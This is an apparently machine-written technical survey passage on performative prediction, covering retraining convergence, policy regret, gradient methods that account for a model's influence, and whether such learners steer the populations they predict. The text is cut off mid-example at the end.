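# Do learners that anticipate their own influence become planners that steer their environment?

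## How can a prediction change the data it is scored on?

Performative prediction is the study of predictive models whose output affects the thing they predict. A video recommender predicts that a visitor will like a clip and puts it at the top of the page, where the visitor sees it first and watches it. A traffic service forecasts a clear road, drivers switch to it, and the road fills up. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field, uses these cases to show that a prediction can be self-fulfilling, like the first, or self-defeating, like the second. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes medical examples of both. When a model estimates that a discharged patient has a high chance of returning to hospital, the estimate triggers follow-up care that keeps the patient at home. When a model estimates a high chance of death, doctors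 can be led to withdraw the treatment that might have prevented it.

The standard theory of machine learning assumes that a model does not affect the data it is scored on. A loss function measures how wrong the model is on each example, and training adjusts the model's parameters, written θ, to minimize the average loss over examples from a fixed distribution. If deploying the model changes which examples turn up, or how they turn out, the distribution depends partly on the model. In practice, when firms see their model's accuracy fall, they call it distribution shift and retrain on newer data.

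### Loss on data that the model has moved

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, the paper that founded the field, made one change to the standard theory. They replaced the fixed distribution with a function, the distribution map D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that results from deploying the model with parameters θ. Each data point z pairs some features (a borrower's income, say) with an outcome (whether the borrower repaid), and the map can move either. A model's performative risk is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment brings about:

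PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Here ℓ(z; θ) is the loss of model θ on the data point z. The parameters appear twice, once in the loss and once in the distribution, and the second appearance causes most of the trouble. To pull the two apart, Perdomo and colleagues define a decoupled performative risk, which scores one model on the data that another model induced:

DPR(φ, θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(φ)

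The deployed model comes first and the scored model second, so PR(θ) is simply DPR(θ, θ).

The best model can now be defined in two ways. A performatively stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data it induced, with those data held fixed. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk, which scores each candidate on the data that candidate would induce. In symbols, the stable θ_PS minimises DPR(θ_PS, θ) over θ, while the optimal θ_PO minimises DPR(θ, θ). If the distribution map is constant, both reduce to the ordinary solution. In general, neither property implies the other.

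Stable and optimal models also differ in how easily anyone can recognise them. To check stability, a model's owner collects data under it, refits, and sees whether the fit improves. Optimality has no such test, because data gathered under one model do not in general reveal how the population would behave under another. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that stability is a property of a single model, whereas establishing optimality requires comparing every model on the data it induces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stable points to echo chambers, since nothing in the data contradicts the model, though a better one may exist.

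Perdomo and colleagues' first example, a biased coin, shows the size of the gap between the stable and optimal models. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX. The true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the coin's own bias and ε is how strongly the prediction pulls the outcome towards itself. A stable model has to match the true probability, so θ = μ + εθ, which gives θ_PS = μ/(1 − ε). The optimal model minimises the performative risk, which is the expected squared error under the true probability. This risk is ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is lowest at θ_PO = μ/(1 − 2ε).

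Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2. When X is +1, the stable model predicts heads with probability 0.75, and heads come up 75% of the time. The optimal model predicts 0.83, and heads come up about 77% of the time. The optimal model is overconfident but has lower risk (0.1833 against 0.1875), because its overconfidence moves the coin further from even, which makes the outcome easier to predict.

### Learning and steering

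Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write down an identity that separates the two sources of low risk. Let φ be the model now in use and θ a candidate to replace it. In the notation above,

PR(θ) = DPR(φ, θ) + [DPR(θ, θ) − DPR(φ, θ)]

This is a tautology, as they acknowledge, since it adds and subtracts the same quantity, but it is still useful. The first term is the candidate's loss on the current data, and they call reducing it learning. The bracket is the change in the candidate's loss when the data move from D(φ) to D(θ), and they call reducing it steering. Suppose a forecaster replaces the stable coin model with the optimal one. The loss on the current data rises from 0.1875 to 0.1944. The data then move, which lowers the loss by 0.0111 to 0.1833. Someone who tested the new model on existing records would reject it, because its whole advantage comes from its effect on the coin.

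How much there is to gain in this way depends on how far a model can move the data. Perdomo and colleagues call a distribution map ε-sensitive if, for every pair of models θ and θ′,

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

The right-hand side contains the ordinary distance between two lists of parameters. The left-hand side is the earth mover's distance (Wasserstein-1 distance) between two distributions. If each distribution is a heap of earth, this is the least work needed to turn one heap into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it is carried. The constant ε therefore limits how far the data can move per unit change in the model. When ε = 0, the distribution is fixed, as in the standard theory. In the coin example, ε is the same ε as in the formula for heads. In a credit-scoring simulation in the same paper, applicants change each feature under their control by ε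 times the weight the model puts on it, which also gives a sensitivity of ε.

When the sensitivity ε is low, a learner has little to gain by steering the data. Suppose the loss changes by at most L per unit change in the data and is strongly convex in the parameters, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere at a rate of at least γ. Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable model then lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one. They also give an example of a map with no finite ε, in which the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below ½ and 0 otherwise. Every forecast leads to an outcome that it fails to match, so no stable forecast exists and refitting swings between 0 and 1 forever, although ½ is an optimal forecast. The sensitivity ε limits only how far the data move. A large movement can make the learner's task harder, as in the example of the drivers and the supposedly clear road.

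### Influence, steering and planning

A bank uses a model to estimate each loan applicant's risk of default. It charges more interest to applicants with higher estimated risk, and the extra interest makes them more likely to default.

That change in the data is an example of influence, which means any change the predictions cause, whether or not the learner gains from it. The bank may not know about it and may lose by it. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that customers can also change their payment habits to suit the model, which spoils the correlations that the model learned. Influence can be deliberate, too. In another of their examples, some school districts in the United States predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate so that staff can help them. The schools want this influence for the pupils' sake, even though it makes the original predictions look worse if the help works.

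Steering is influence that is selected because it moves the data to where the learner's loss is lower. Suppose a bank tests two scoring models by comparing their errors on the loans made using each one. The models are equally accurate on past records, but one gives borderline applicants harsher scores, which raises their interest rates so much that nearly all of them default. These applicants were the hardest to predict and are now easy to predict, so the harsher model has the lower error and the bank keeps it. This can happen without anyone at the bank wanting defaults or understanding why that model had the lower error. The lower error is not evidence that anyone is better off, because a borrower who is certain to default is as predictable as one who is certain to repay.

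The bracket in the identity is negative whenever the new data are easier for the new model. This can happen by luck, even to a bank that has never considered its influence, so the bracket alone cannot show whether steering in this sense has taken place. We also need to know why the learner ended up with that model.

Planning means choosing a present action for its predicted effect on later states, even if it makes present results worse. The bank would be planning if it adopted a model that it expected to be less accurate this year so that a year of high interest would ruin borderline applicants' credit records and make applicants easier to classify in every later year. A bank that judged each model only by the following year's loans would have no reason to do this.

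The usual model for such trade-offs is the Markov decision problem. At each step, the world is in some state and the agent picks an action, which yields a reward and sets the probabilities of the next state. The agent tries to maximize its total reward over time, usually with discounting, so that later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its weight. With a factor of 0, only the immediate reward counts, so the agent never benefits from giving up reward now to get more later.

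Kehrenberg and colleagues observe that performative prediction fits this scheme. The actions are the models one could deploy, the distribution map takes the place of the probabilities of the next state, and the reward is the risk with its sign reversed, since lower risk is better. But it is a very simple case, because the basic framework has no memory and the population responds to each model as if it were the first one deployed. The optimal coin model therefore steers, but there is no later state to plan for. Borrowers' credit records do preserve their history, so lending decisions can become a full problem of planning over time.

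### From Morgenstern to machine learning

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting could not work with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone. He reasoned that a forecast published with enough authority would set off economic activity that altered the outcome. He thought this was a basic difference between predicting social events and predicting natural ones. The sociologist Robert Merton's 1948 work on self-fulfilling prophecies widened the debate, and Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, reads two 1954 papers as attempts to answer it.

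Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied market prices, and Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the leading candidate or towards the underdog. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished a private prediction, which has no effect on events, from a public one, which may. If R(ŷ) is the outcome that follows when the forecaster publishes ŷ, with both on a scale from 0 to 1, then a correct public prediction is a value for which R(ŷ) = ŷ. Such a value must exist if R is continuous. The difference R(ŷ) − ŷ cannot be negative at ŷ = 0, because no outcome lies below 0, and it cannot be positive at ŷ = 1, because no outcome lies above 1, so it must equal zero somewhere from 0 to 1. With many variables, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result. The argument fails for the forecast that always undermines itself only because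 the response to that forecast jumps at ½, so R is not continuous.

Palacio-Vera points out, however, that the forecaster would have to know R, including how far people will believe the forecast, and might never find the correct value even though it exists. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) goes further. In its model of market exchange under uncertainty, even an otherwise well-behaved economy may have no statistically correct public prediction unless the forecaster draws on a very narrow class of data.

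Economists continued to study the feedback between forecasts and behaviour, while statistics and machine learning assumed a fixed distribution until recently, according to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner. The 2020 framework changed the economists' problem in two ways. Its predictions concern individuals rather than one aggregate such as a price, and its models may be unable to predict perfectly even when their predictions are kept private. The second change means that a stable model may not be optimal. In the 1954 setting, a correct public prediction has no error, so no other prediction can improve on it. When some error is unavoidable, one self-consistent prediction can be much worse than another.

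*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that calibrated predictions can always be found efficiently if outcomes are bounded, the predictions affect only outcomes, and the forecaster may randomise. Predictions are calibrated if, for example, events forecast at 70% happen 70% of the time. The result holds even when a small change in the prediction causes a jump in outcomes. But the paper also shows that these predictions can be perfectly calibrated while explaining none of the variation in outcomes and having the highest performative risk of any model in the comparison.

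In an extreme case, an event happens with exactly the probability that the forecaster announces. Every announcement is then correct, so calibration gives no reason to prefer one to another. But the expected squared error is highest, at ¼, when the forecaster announces 50%, and falls to zero at 0% or 100%, where the announcement makes the outcome certain. A learner that minimises performative risk, the expected error on the outcomes its own predictions produce, will therefore announce 0% or 100%.

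A learner that anticipates its own influence chooses an outcome along with its forecast. It may only take advantage of the next batch of data, or it may accept large errors for a long time to bring a population into a state where people are easy to predict. These are very different systems. The argument that the first leads to the second depends on whether a learner becomes a planner just by optimising with its influence instead of ignoring it.

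## Does a learner that only retrains steer anything?

The learner that ignores its influence is the baseline for that argument. It deploys a model, collects the data that follow, fits a new model to them, deploys the new model, and repeats. Perdomo and colleagues call this repeated risk minimization. If θ_t is the model in use in round t, its replacement θ_{t+1} is the θ that minimises

DPR(θ_t, θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ_t)

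The candidate θ appears only in the loss. The distribution depends on θ_t, which is already in use, so the update scores every candidate on the same data. The update therefore minimises the learning term in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's identity and leaves out the steering term.

In the biased coin example, retraining loses the advantage that the optimal model gains by shifting the coin's bias. With μ and ε both 0.2, each refit sets θ_{t+1} = 0.2 + 0.2θ_t, so repeated refits approach the stable value of 0.25. The optimal model has θ at one third and is overconfident, so if a forecaster starts there, the first refit lowers θ to 0.267 and the second lowers it to 0.253. Each refit improves the fit to the current data but raises the performative risk, which goes from 0.1833 to 0.1860 after the first refit and then approaches 0.1875.

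### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges under three conditions. The loss must be strongly convex in the parameters, with curvature at least γ. It must also be smooth, meaning its slope with respect to the parameters changes by at most β per unit change in the parameters or the data. The sensitivity ε of the distribution map must be below γ/β. Retraining then approaches a unique stable model from any starting point, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to it by at most ρ = εβ/γ.

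If two models are a distance r apart, the data they induce differ by at most εr in earth mover's distance. Because the loss is smooth, the slope of the average loss at any given candidate differs between the two datasets by at most βεr. Because the loss is strongly convex, its slope changes at a rate of at least γ, so the minima, which are the two refitted models, are at most βεr/γ = ρr apart. If ρ is below 1, each round of retraining brings any two models closer together, and Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that all starting points converge on a single model, though not that its loss is low.

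Retraining can fail if any of the conditions is missing. Suppose the loss is yθ, which is a straight line in θ and so not strongly convex, and the outcome y equals εθ. If θ must lie between −1 and 1, repeated refitting from any start except 0 makes θ jump between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is.

The condition on ε is the one that fails when the forecast always undermines itself. A forecast of 0 produces an outcome of 1 and a forecast of 1 produces an outcome of 0, so the refits alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Under squared error, each refit has a loss of 0 on the latest data but a loss of 1, the highest possible, once it is used. A constant forecast of ½ would have a loss of only ¼.

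Jumps in the distribution map are common in practice, because people often act on thresholds. If doctors treat every patient above a certain risk score, the odds of illness change abruptly at that score. Even when the map is continuous, a better search method would not always find a stable model. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that when ρ is even slightly above 1, finding a single stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, which probably has no efficient algorithm. This holds even for squared error and data that shift linearly with the model. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* shows that refitting to snapshots from earlier rounds as well as the latest data converges for a broader class of problems than plain retraining does.

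### Stable mixtures for any population

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids these obstacles by letting the learner randomise. Suppose a school district draws one of several models at random for each pupil, and the pupil responds to that model's prediction. The mixture of models is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss than the mixture on the resulting pooled data.

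Their method for finding such a mixture comes from online learning, in which a learner picks a model θ_t each round and then sees a data point z_t. Its regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed model in hindsight:

Regret_T = Σ ℓ(z_t; θ_t) − min_θ Σ ℓ(z_t; θ)

An algorithm is no-regret if its regret grows more slowly than T even when an opponent chooses each data point after seeing θ_t. Farina and Perdomo proved that for any deterministic no-regret algorithm with a bounded loss, the mixture formed by drawing at random from the models it deployed is stable to within Regret_T/T, on average over the data. This holds however the population responds to the models.

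By the definition of regret, the algorithm's average loss on the data that actually occurred exceeds that of any fixed model by at most Regret_T/T. Stability concerns expected losses, so the proof must also account for random differences between actual and expected losses. These differences, whose running total is a martingale, average out to zero because the algorithm chooses θ_t before z_t is drawn from D(θ_t). This holds however D(θ_t) depends on θ_t.

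Refitting only to the latest batch does not guarantee no regret. In the alternating example, it loses 1 per round, while a constant forecast of ½ loses ¼. If the loss is strongly convex and its slope is bounded, refitting to all the data so far does guarantee no regret, and average regret shrinks roughly as (log T)/T over T rounds. In the same example, this method forecasts 0, 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½, and its forecasts approach ½. That is the optimal forecast here, but Farina and Perdomo stress that stable mixtures are not always optimal.

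A large platform may be able to deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year, so the number of deployments matters too. In a follow-up paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) gave a method that comes within δ of stability after roughly d log(1/δ) deployments for a convex loss with d parameters. The earlier method needed a number that grows as a power of 1/δ. They also showed that averaging the parameters of the models in their mixture gives a single stable model if ρ is at most 1 and the smoothness and convexity conditions of 2020 hold.

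The first of these papers also covers stateful environments, where the data in round t may depend in any way on every model deployed so far. The same proof shows that the models a no-regret algorithm deploys have an average loss at most Regret_T/T higher than that of any fixed model, when both are measured on the data that the deployed models produced.

### Regret with and without influence

This last qualification is why the theorem needs no assumption about the population. Regret compares the deployed models with a rival on data that the deployed models produced, so it leaves out any change the rival would have caused in people's behaviour.

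In the earlier example, the event happens with exactly the probability the forecaster announces. A forecaster who announces 50% in each of 1,000 rounds has a total squared error of 250. The best fixed forecast in hindsight is the share of rounds in which the event happened. On the same outcomes, it would have reduced the error by only about 0.25 on average, so the forecaster has almost no regret. But announcing 0% every time would have prevented the event in every round and reduced the error to zero.

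Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, introduced policy regret to count such differences. They write the loss in round t as a function f_t of all the learner's actions so far, x₁ to x_t. For a constant rival action y, the two measures are:

Ordinary regret: Σ [f_t(x₁, …, x_{t−1}, x_t) − f_t(x₁, …, x_{t−1}, y)]

Policy regret: Σ [f_t(x₁, …, x_t) − f_t(y, …, y)]

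Ordinary regret keeps the learner's real history and substitutes the rival's action, y, only in the current round. Policy regret replaces the whole history, so it measures what would have happened if the learner had played y from the start. Farina and Perdomo's version of ordinary regret also keeps the current data point fixed, so it scores the rival on the point that the learner's current model produced.

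Ordinary regret and policy regret can differ as much as possible. Suppose one first action causes a loss of 1 in every later round, whatever the learner does next, and every other first action causes no loss. A learner that starts with the bad action has no ordinary regret, because no later change would have helped, but its policy regret grows by 1 every round. Since the environment may attach this loss to whichever first action a learner is likely to take, no algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against an environment with unlimited memory.

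Arora and colleagues offer a remedy for environments whose responses depend only on the last m rounds. The learner repeats each action for a block of more than m rounds, so the effects of earlier actions wear off before the block ends, and judges the action by its average loss over the block. With this change, an algorithm whose ordinary regret grows as √T has policy regret that grows as T^(2/3). The learner now chooses actions partly for their effect on the environment, so it can steer, which naive retraining does not do.

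A learner can even achieve low ordinary regret by influencing its environment harmfully. Arora and colleagues describe an algorithm that keeps repeating one action, to which the environment always responds by assigning the maximum loss to every action. The algorithm's regret stays low, but it is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) also argues that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation when the adversary adapts. Farina and Perdomo have since interpreted low regret to mean that a learner has no reason to retrain. This is useful to a firm that wants stable models, but it does not make the resulting data any better for the firm or anyone else.

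### Influence without an aim

In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) constructed a problem in which retraining converges to the worst available model. In a version with simple numbers, the model is a number θ between −1 and 1, the outcome z is 0.75θ, and the loss is ½θ² − θz. For a given z, the best refit is θ = z, so each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75 and θ shrinks towards 0. But the performative risk, which is the loss after z has responded to θ, is ½θ² − 0.75θ² = −¼θ². This is highest at 0 and lowest at −1 and 1.

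In their construction, this happens whenever ε lies between γ/2β and γ/β. That is inside the range where the 2020 theorem guarantees convergence, so retraining is guaranteed to reach the worst model. The bound of 2Lε/γ on the distance between stable and optimal models is 1.5 here, which excludes no allowed model because they are all within 1 of the stable one. A learner that steered would move away from the stable model at 0, since that lowers its loss.

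Retraining can also move the data far in a direction nobody chose. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models one police officer who covers two areas. Each day the officer visits one area, chosen with probability proportional to its recorded incidents, and adds any crime found to the record. If the two areas have equal crime rates, the long-run share of visits to each is random, with a distribution that depends only on the initial records. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the second area's long-run share is 100%, with probability 1.

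Ensign and colleagues then ran the model with figures for drug crime in Oakland, California, using the two areas with the most recorded incidents. Based on estimated crime rates, the top area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but the model sent it 100%. Adding crimes that residents had reported made the allocation less extreme but still wrong. They also simulated PredPol, a commercial program that the Los Angeles police and other forces used, and its allocations varied widely from run to run.

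Filtering the data corrected the problem. If 90% of patrols go to an area, the filter discards 90% of the crimes that officers discover there, which cancels the effect of the extra patrols. In the simulations, the patrol allocations then settled around the true crime rates.

The patrols in this model affect only how much crime is recorded, not how much occurs. Once every patrol goes to one area, all newly discovered crime will be there, so the data become easier to predict. But the patrols concentrated there because the area generated more records, and no one selected a model for having lower error on the data it brought about. The learner therefore influences its data without steering, though this can do as much harm as steering would.

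The policing loop ends in a stable state because, once every patrol is in one area, each new discovery confirms the model. The loop is therefore consistent with Farina and Perdomo's claim that common learning algorithms prevent runaway feedback loops, by which they mean loops in which the developer has to keep changing the model.

### Where retraining drifts

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, offers a more hopeful account of where retraining leads. Suppose that people's average watch time for a video x is

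a·q(x) + b·h(x)

where q(x) is the video's quality, h(x) is the watch time that the platform predicted, and a and b are the strengths of the two effects. The prediction matters because the platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently. Hardt calls q a stable signal, because it does not depend on the model. If the platform retrains with squared error plus a penalty of strength k on large predictions, the update is

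f_{t+1} = (a·q + b·f_t)/(1 + k)

The predictions converge from every starting point if b is between −(1 + k) and 1 + k, and the limit is a·q/(1 + k − b). If a is 0.1 and b is 0.9, so that the platform's own ranking matters nine times as much as quality, the predictions still converge to q without a penalty, but slowly, because each round closes only a tenth of the remaining gap. If b is 3 instead, predictions without a penalty roughly triple every round. With k = 6, they converge to 0.025q, which is much too low as a forecast of watch time but puts the videos in the right order. For rankings, the platform can instead rescale its predictions to a fixed overall size after each refit. Hardt proves that this recovers the right order for any positive b, unless the initial predictions are exactly the reverse of the stable signal.

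The result depends on promotion having the same effect on every video. Hardt also shows that when the effect varies and there is no penalty, the limit is a·q(x)/(1 − b(x)), as long as the absolute value of b(x) stays safely below 1. Suppose quality contributes 0.10 to one video's watch time and 0.12 to another's, but b(x) is 0.9 for the first and 0.8 for the second. The predictions converge to 1.0 and 0.6, so the worse video ranks higher because it responds more to promotion. Hardt also assumes that no item disappears from the data, whereas in the policing model an area without patrols produces no discoveries. Residents' reports arrive regardless of where patrols go, so they are a somewhat stable signal, and they made the allocation less extreme.

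The same arithmetic applies to language models that train partly on their own output. In Hardt's idealised setup, if 10% of each round's training text is fresh human writing and the rest comes from the latest model, the gap between the model's word probabilities and those of human writing shrinks by 10% per round.

Populations also change for reasons unrelated to any model. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, represent this by drawing a share α_t of the data in round t from an outside distribution P_t that the model cannot affect:

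D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t)D(θ) + α_t P_t

Because the outside data dilute the feedback, retraining now brings the model closer to the current stable model if (1 − α_t)ρ is below 1. If at least half the data always come from outside, the population can therefore be up to twice as sensitive as the 2020 theorem allows. But the stable model now moves as P_t changes. Lee and Zrnic score each round's retrained model and stable model on the data each would induce, and add up how much worse the retrained models do. They prove that this total is at most a constant times the initial distance to the stable model plus the total distance the stable model travels. The bound therefore compares retraining only with the stable models, which may themselves be far from optimal.

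They tested this in a simulation based on the records of 30,000 credit-card customers, in which some applicants adjusted their features to suit the model and an outside group did not. When the outside group changed at random every round, retraining did better the faster that group's share of the data shrank. When the outside group stayed the same, retraining did better the more slowly its share shrank, and did best when all the data came from this group, which the model could not influence.

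## What changes when the learner follows the gradient through its own influence?

Retraining treats the latest data as fixed. A learner can instead follow the gradient of its performative risk downhill. This gradient includes both the change in fit and the shift in the data that adjusting the parameters would cause, so the learner takes account of its influence at every step.

### The term that retraining drops

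Suppose that the data under model θ have a probability density p(z; θ). The performative risk is then

PR(θ) = ∫ ℓ(z; θ) p(z; θ) dz

Both factors contain θ, so the product rule gives two terms:

∇PR(θ) = E[∇ℓ(z; θ)] + E[ℓ(z; θ) ∇log p(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

The first term measures how the loss changes with the model when the data are held fixed. Anyone can estimate it by averaging over the latest data. Repeated gradient descent, which retrains by taking one small step per deployment instead of refitting completely, uses only this term. The second term measures how the loss changes as the data shift when the model's predictions are held fixed. It is positive if a small increase in θ makes high-loss data points more common, and negative if it makes them rarer. For a very small change in the model, the two terms correspond to what Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning and steering.

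At a stable model, the first term is zero unless the model lies at the edge of the allowed range, so any slope in the risk comes from the learner's influence. In the biased coin example, with μ and ε both 0.2, the first term is 1.6θ − 0.4 and the second is −0.4θ. At the stable value of 0.25, they equal 0 and −0.1, so raising θ lowers the risk. At the optimal value of one third, they equal 0.133 and −0.133 and cancel. The optimal model therefore doesn't fit its own data as well as possible, and raising θ further would worsen that fit at the same rate as the shift in the data would lower the risk.

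The balance also doesn't always exist. In the earlier example of an event that happens with the announced probability p, the first term is zero everywhere and the second, under squared error, is 1 − 2p. A learner that starts at 49% and follows the gradient ends at 0%, while one that starts at 51% ends at 100%, so the starting forecast determines whether the event happens.

A gradient carries only local information, so a learner that follows it is sure to reach an optimal model only if the performative risk is convex, which a convex loss does not guarantee. Miller and colleagues proved that, under the smoothness and strong convexity conditions of 2020, the performative risk is convex if ε is at most γ/2β, half the level below which retraining is sure to converge. Their proof also requires the population to respond to a blend of two models with data that are no harder, for any fixed model,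 than a mixture of the data that the two models produce separately. If the data shift or stretch in proportion to θ, the risk can be convex however strong the influence is.

### Inferring the response from past deployments

The second term is hard to estimate because a sample from D(θ) shows where the data are now, not how they would change if θ changed. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) makes this easier by assuming that the data follow a distribution of known form whose parameters depend on θ in an unknown way. In most of the paper's experiments, that distribution is normal with a fixed spread, and only its mean, f(θ), depends on θ.

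Their algorithm, performative gradient descent, spends its first few rounds on repeated gradient descent to build up a history. In each later round it estimates f(θ) from the mean of the new sample. It then compares the means and parameters of recent deployments and fits a line through the differences, which gives an estimate of the slope f′(θ). With one parameter and one-dimensional data, the influence term is the average over the sample of

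ℓ(z; θ) · f′(θ) · (z − f(θ))/σ²

where σ² is the variance. If points above the mean have higher losses than points below it, a model change that raises the mean also raises the loss, and the formula is positive. The algorithm adds this estimate to the ordinary gradient and takes a step.

Fitting the line requires at least as many past deployments as the model has parameters. If the steps between deployments are very small, sampling noise hides the differences between them, and if the steps are large, a straight line approximates a curved response poorly. Izzo and colleagues prove that in the one-parameter normal case, with a convex performative risk, the algorithm reaches a point where the gradient is nearly zero, within a margin that depends on the errors in estimating f.

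They tested performative gradient descent on simulated populations, repeating each experiment ten times. In one, a seller tries to maximise revenue by setting prices between 0 and 5 for five goods. Average demand for each good is about 6.5 at a price of zero and falls by 1.5 for every unit of price. Repeated gradient descent treats demand as fixed, so higher prices always appear to bring in more money. It raised prices to between 4.28 and 4.48, where average demand and revenue are zero. Performative gradient descent followed the same path for 14 rounds, then reversed and settled at the optimal prices, which are half as high and earn about 36 per customer under the experiment's constants.

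The gap between retraining and the optimum was wider in a regression experiment. The model predicts θ times a feature x, and the outcome is (1.67 + 1.67θ) times x, plus noise. The loss includes a penalty on large θ. Each refit steepens the relationship that the next refit has to match, and retraining ends at θ of about 8.0, where the true slope is 15.0. Performative gradient descent converged to the optimum, θ of about −0.84, where the true slope is 0.26. This model gets the sign of the relationship wrong, but its predictions keep the outcomes small, and its performative risk is more than ten times lower than the retrained model's.

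The gain was smaller in a simulated spam filter, where spammers alter a feature of their messages to get past the filter and ordinary senders do not react. Performative gradient descent had about 9% lower risk than repeated gradient descent. Complete refitting alternated between two filters and did much worse than both gradient methods.

These experiments show that a learner can find the optimum when it assumes the correct form of the response. Izzo and colleagues generated the data from the same kinds of distribution that the algorithm assumes, and in the spam experiment they also built in the fact that ordinary senders do not react. The experiments therefore cannot show how well the method would work if a population responded in a way its designers had not foreseen.

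### Probing the population

A learner can avoid assumptions about the shape of the data by changing the model slightly and seeing what happens to its loss. Such methods are called zeroth-order, because they use values of the risk and no formula for its slope. In the version that Lee and Zrnic analyse, the learner picks a random direction u of length 1, deploys the two models θ + δu and θ − δu, and estimates the gradient as

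g = (d/2δ) · [PR(θ + δu) − PR(θ − δu)] · u

where d is the number of parameters and δ is a small distance. It then takes a step against g and repeats. On average, g equals the gradient of a slightly smoothed version of the performative risk.

Lee and Zrnic suggest splitting the population in half and giving each half one of the models. This is close to an A/B test, in which a firm tries two versions of a product on different users and keeps the better one. Each version is scored on the users who experienced it, so the comparison includes its influence on them. A firm that tunes a model through a long series of such tests follows both terms of the gradient, even if nobody there has thought about influence. The split works only if the halves do not affect each other, which would not hold for drivers who share roads.

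Lee and Zrnic prove regret bounds for this learner. They compare each deployed model with the optimal model for that round and score each on the data it would induce, which is a stricter standard than ordinary regret. If the performative risk is convex, the total regret over T rounds is at most of order

d√T · (1 + V)

where V is the total distance that the optimal model travels because of changes in the outside world. If V is zero, the average excess risk per round falls at least as fast as d/√T, so four times as many rounds halve the bound. If the learner can deploy only one model per round and sees one person's loss, the bound is of order √d · T^(3/4) · (1 + V), and halving the average takes sixteen times as many rounds.

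A larger share of outside data makes the performative risk more likely to be convex, because the part of the risk that comes from outside data is convex whenever the loss is. But if outside changes shift the optimal model by a fixed amount every round, V grows in proportion to T and the bound guarantees nothing. The paper's simulations cover only retraining methods, so only these theorems support its case for the anticipating learner.

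Probing also intervenes in people's lives. To learn how interest rates affect defaults, a lender has to charge some applicants more than it otherwise would and count the extra defaults. Those applicants pay higher rates, and some default, even if the lender ends up with a model that does not steer. Performative gradient descent needs no separate probes, but it too can learn how people respond only by deploying different models.

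### Ruling out models without deploying them

A learner that uses small probes finds the nearest low point of the risk, which may not be the lowest. To find the lowest, it has to explore more widely. The standard framework for this is the bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options and sees only the chosen option's payoff.

Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, point out that a learner in performative prediction sees more than this. After deploying φ it has a sample from D(φ), and it can compute the loss of any other model θ on that sample. It remains ignorant only of how far the data would move if it deployed θ, and the sensitivity ε limits that movement. If the loss changes by at most L per unit change in the data, then

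DPR(φ, θ) − Lε‖θ − φ‖ ≤ PR(θ) ≤ DPR(φ, θ) + Lε‖θ − φ‖

Suppose Lε is 0.2 and the deployed model has a risk of 0.25. A candidate model at a distance of 0.5 from the deployed one has a loss of 0.6 on the current data. Its influence could lower that loss by at most 0.1, so its performative risk is at least 0.5. This is higher than the deployed model's risk, so the learner can discard the candidate without deploying it.

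The algorithm works in phases. In each phase it spreads a grid over the models it has not yet discarded, deploys grid points one at a time, and uses the bounds to eliminate others. The next phase uses a finer grid and larger samples. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that its regret is, up to logarithmic factors, at most of order

√T + T^((d+1)/(d+2)) · (Lε)^(d/(d+2))

Here d measures how many dimensions the near-optimal models occupy, and is at most the number of parameters. The proof does not require the performative risk to be convex. If ε is zero, the second part disappears, because one deployment reveals the distribution and only sampling error remains. If the influence is substantial and d is 10, the second part grows as T^(11/12), so halving the average regret bound takes about 4,000 times as many rounds. The algorithm also requires the value of Lε in advance, but the sensitivity of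 a real population is generally unknown. A learner that can fit an explicit model of the response needs far less exploration.

Jagadeesan and colleagues describe exploration's effect on people's welfare as an important limitation, because every deployment has consequences for the population. They consider it an advantage that the algorithm can discard bad regions without trying them, and they recommend further constraints to keep exploration safe. Those constraints would have to come from outside the loss function, because the algorithm discards only models that are bad for the learner.

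### When there is nothing to steer towards

Taking account of influence need not lead to steering. Suppose that a model consists of a single number θ, which it predicts for everyone, and that the outcomes are normal with mean 1 + 0.2θ. The prediction pulls outcomes towards itself. The loss is half the squared error, so the performative risk is half the squared gap between prediction and mean, plus half the variance:

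PR(θ) = ½(1 − 0.8θ)² + ½ · variance

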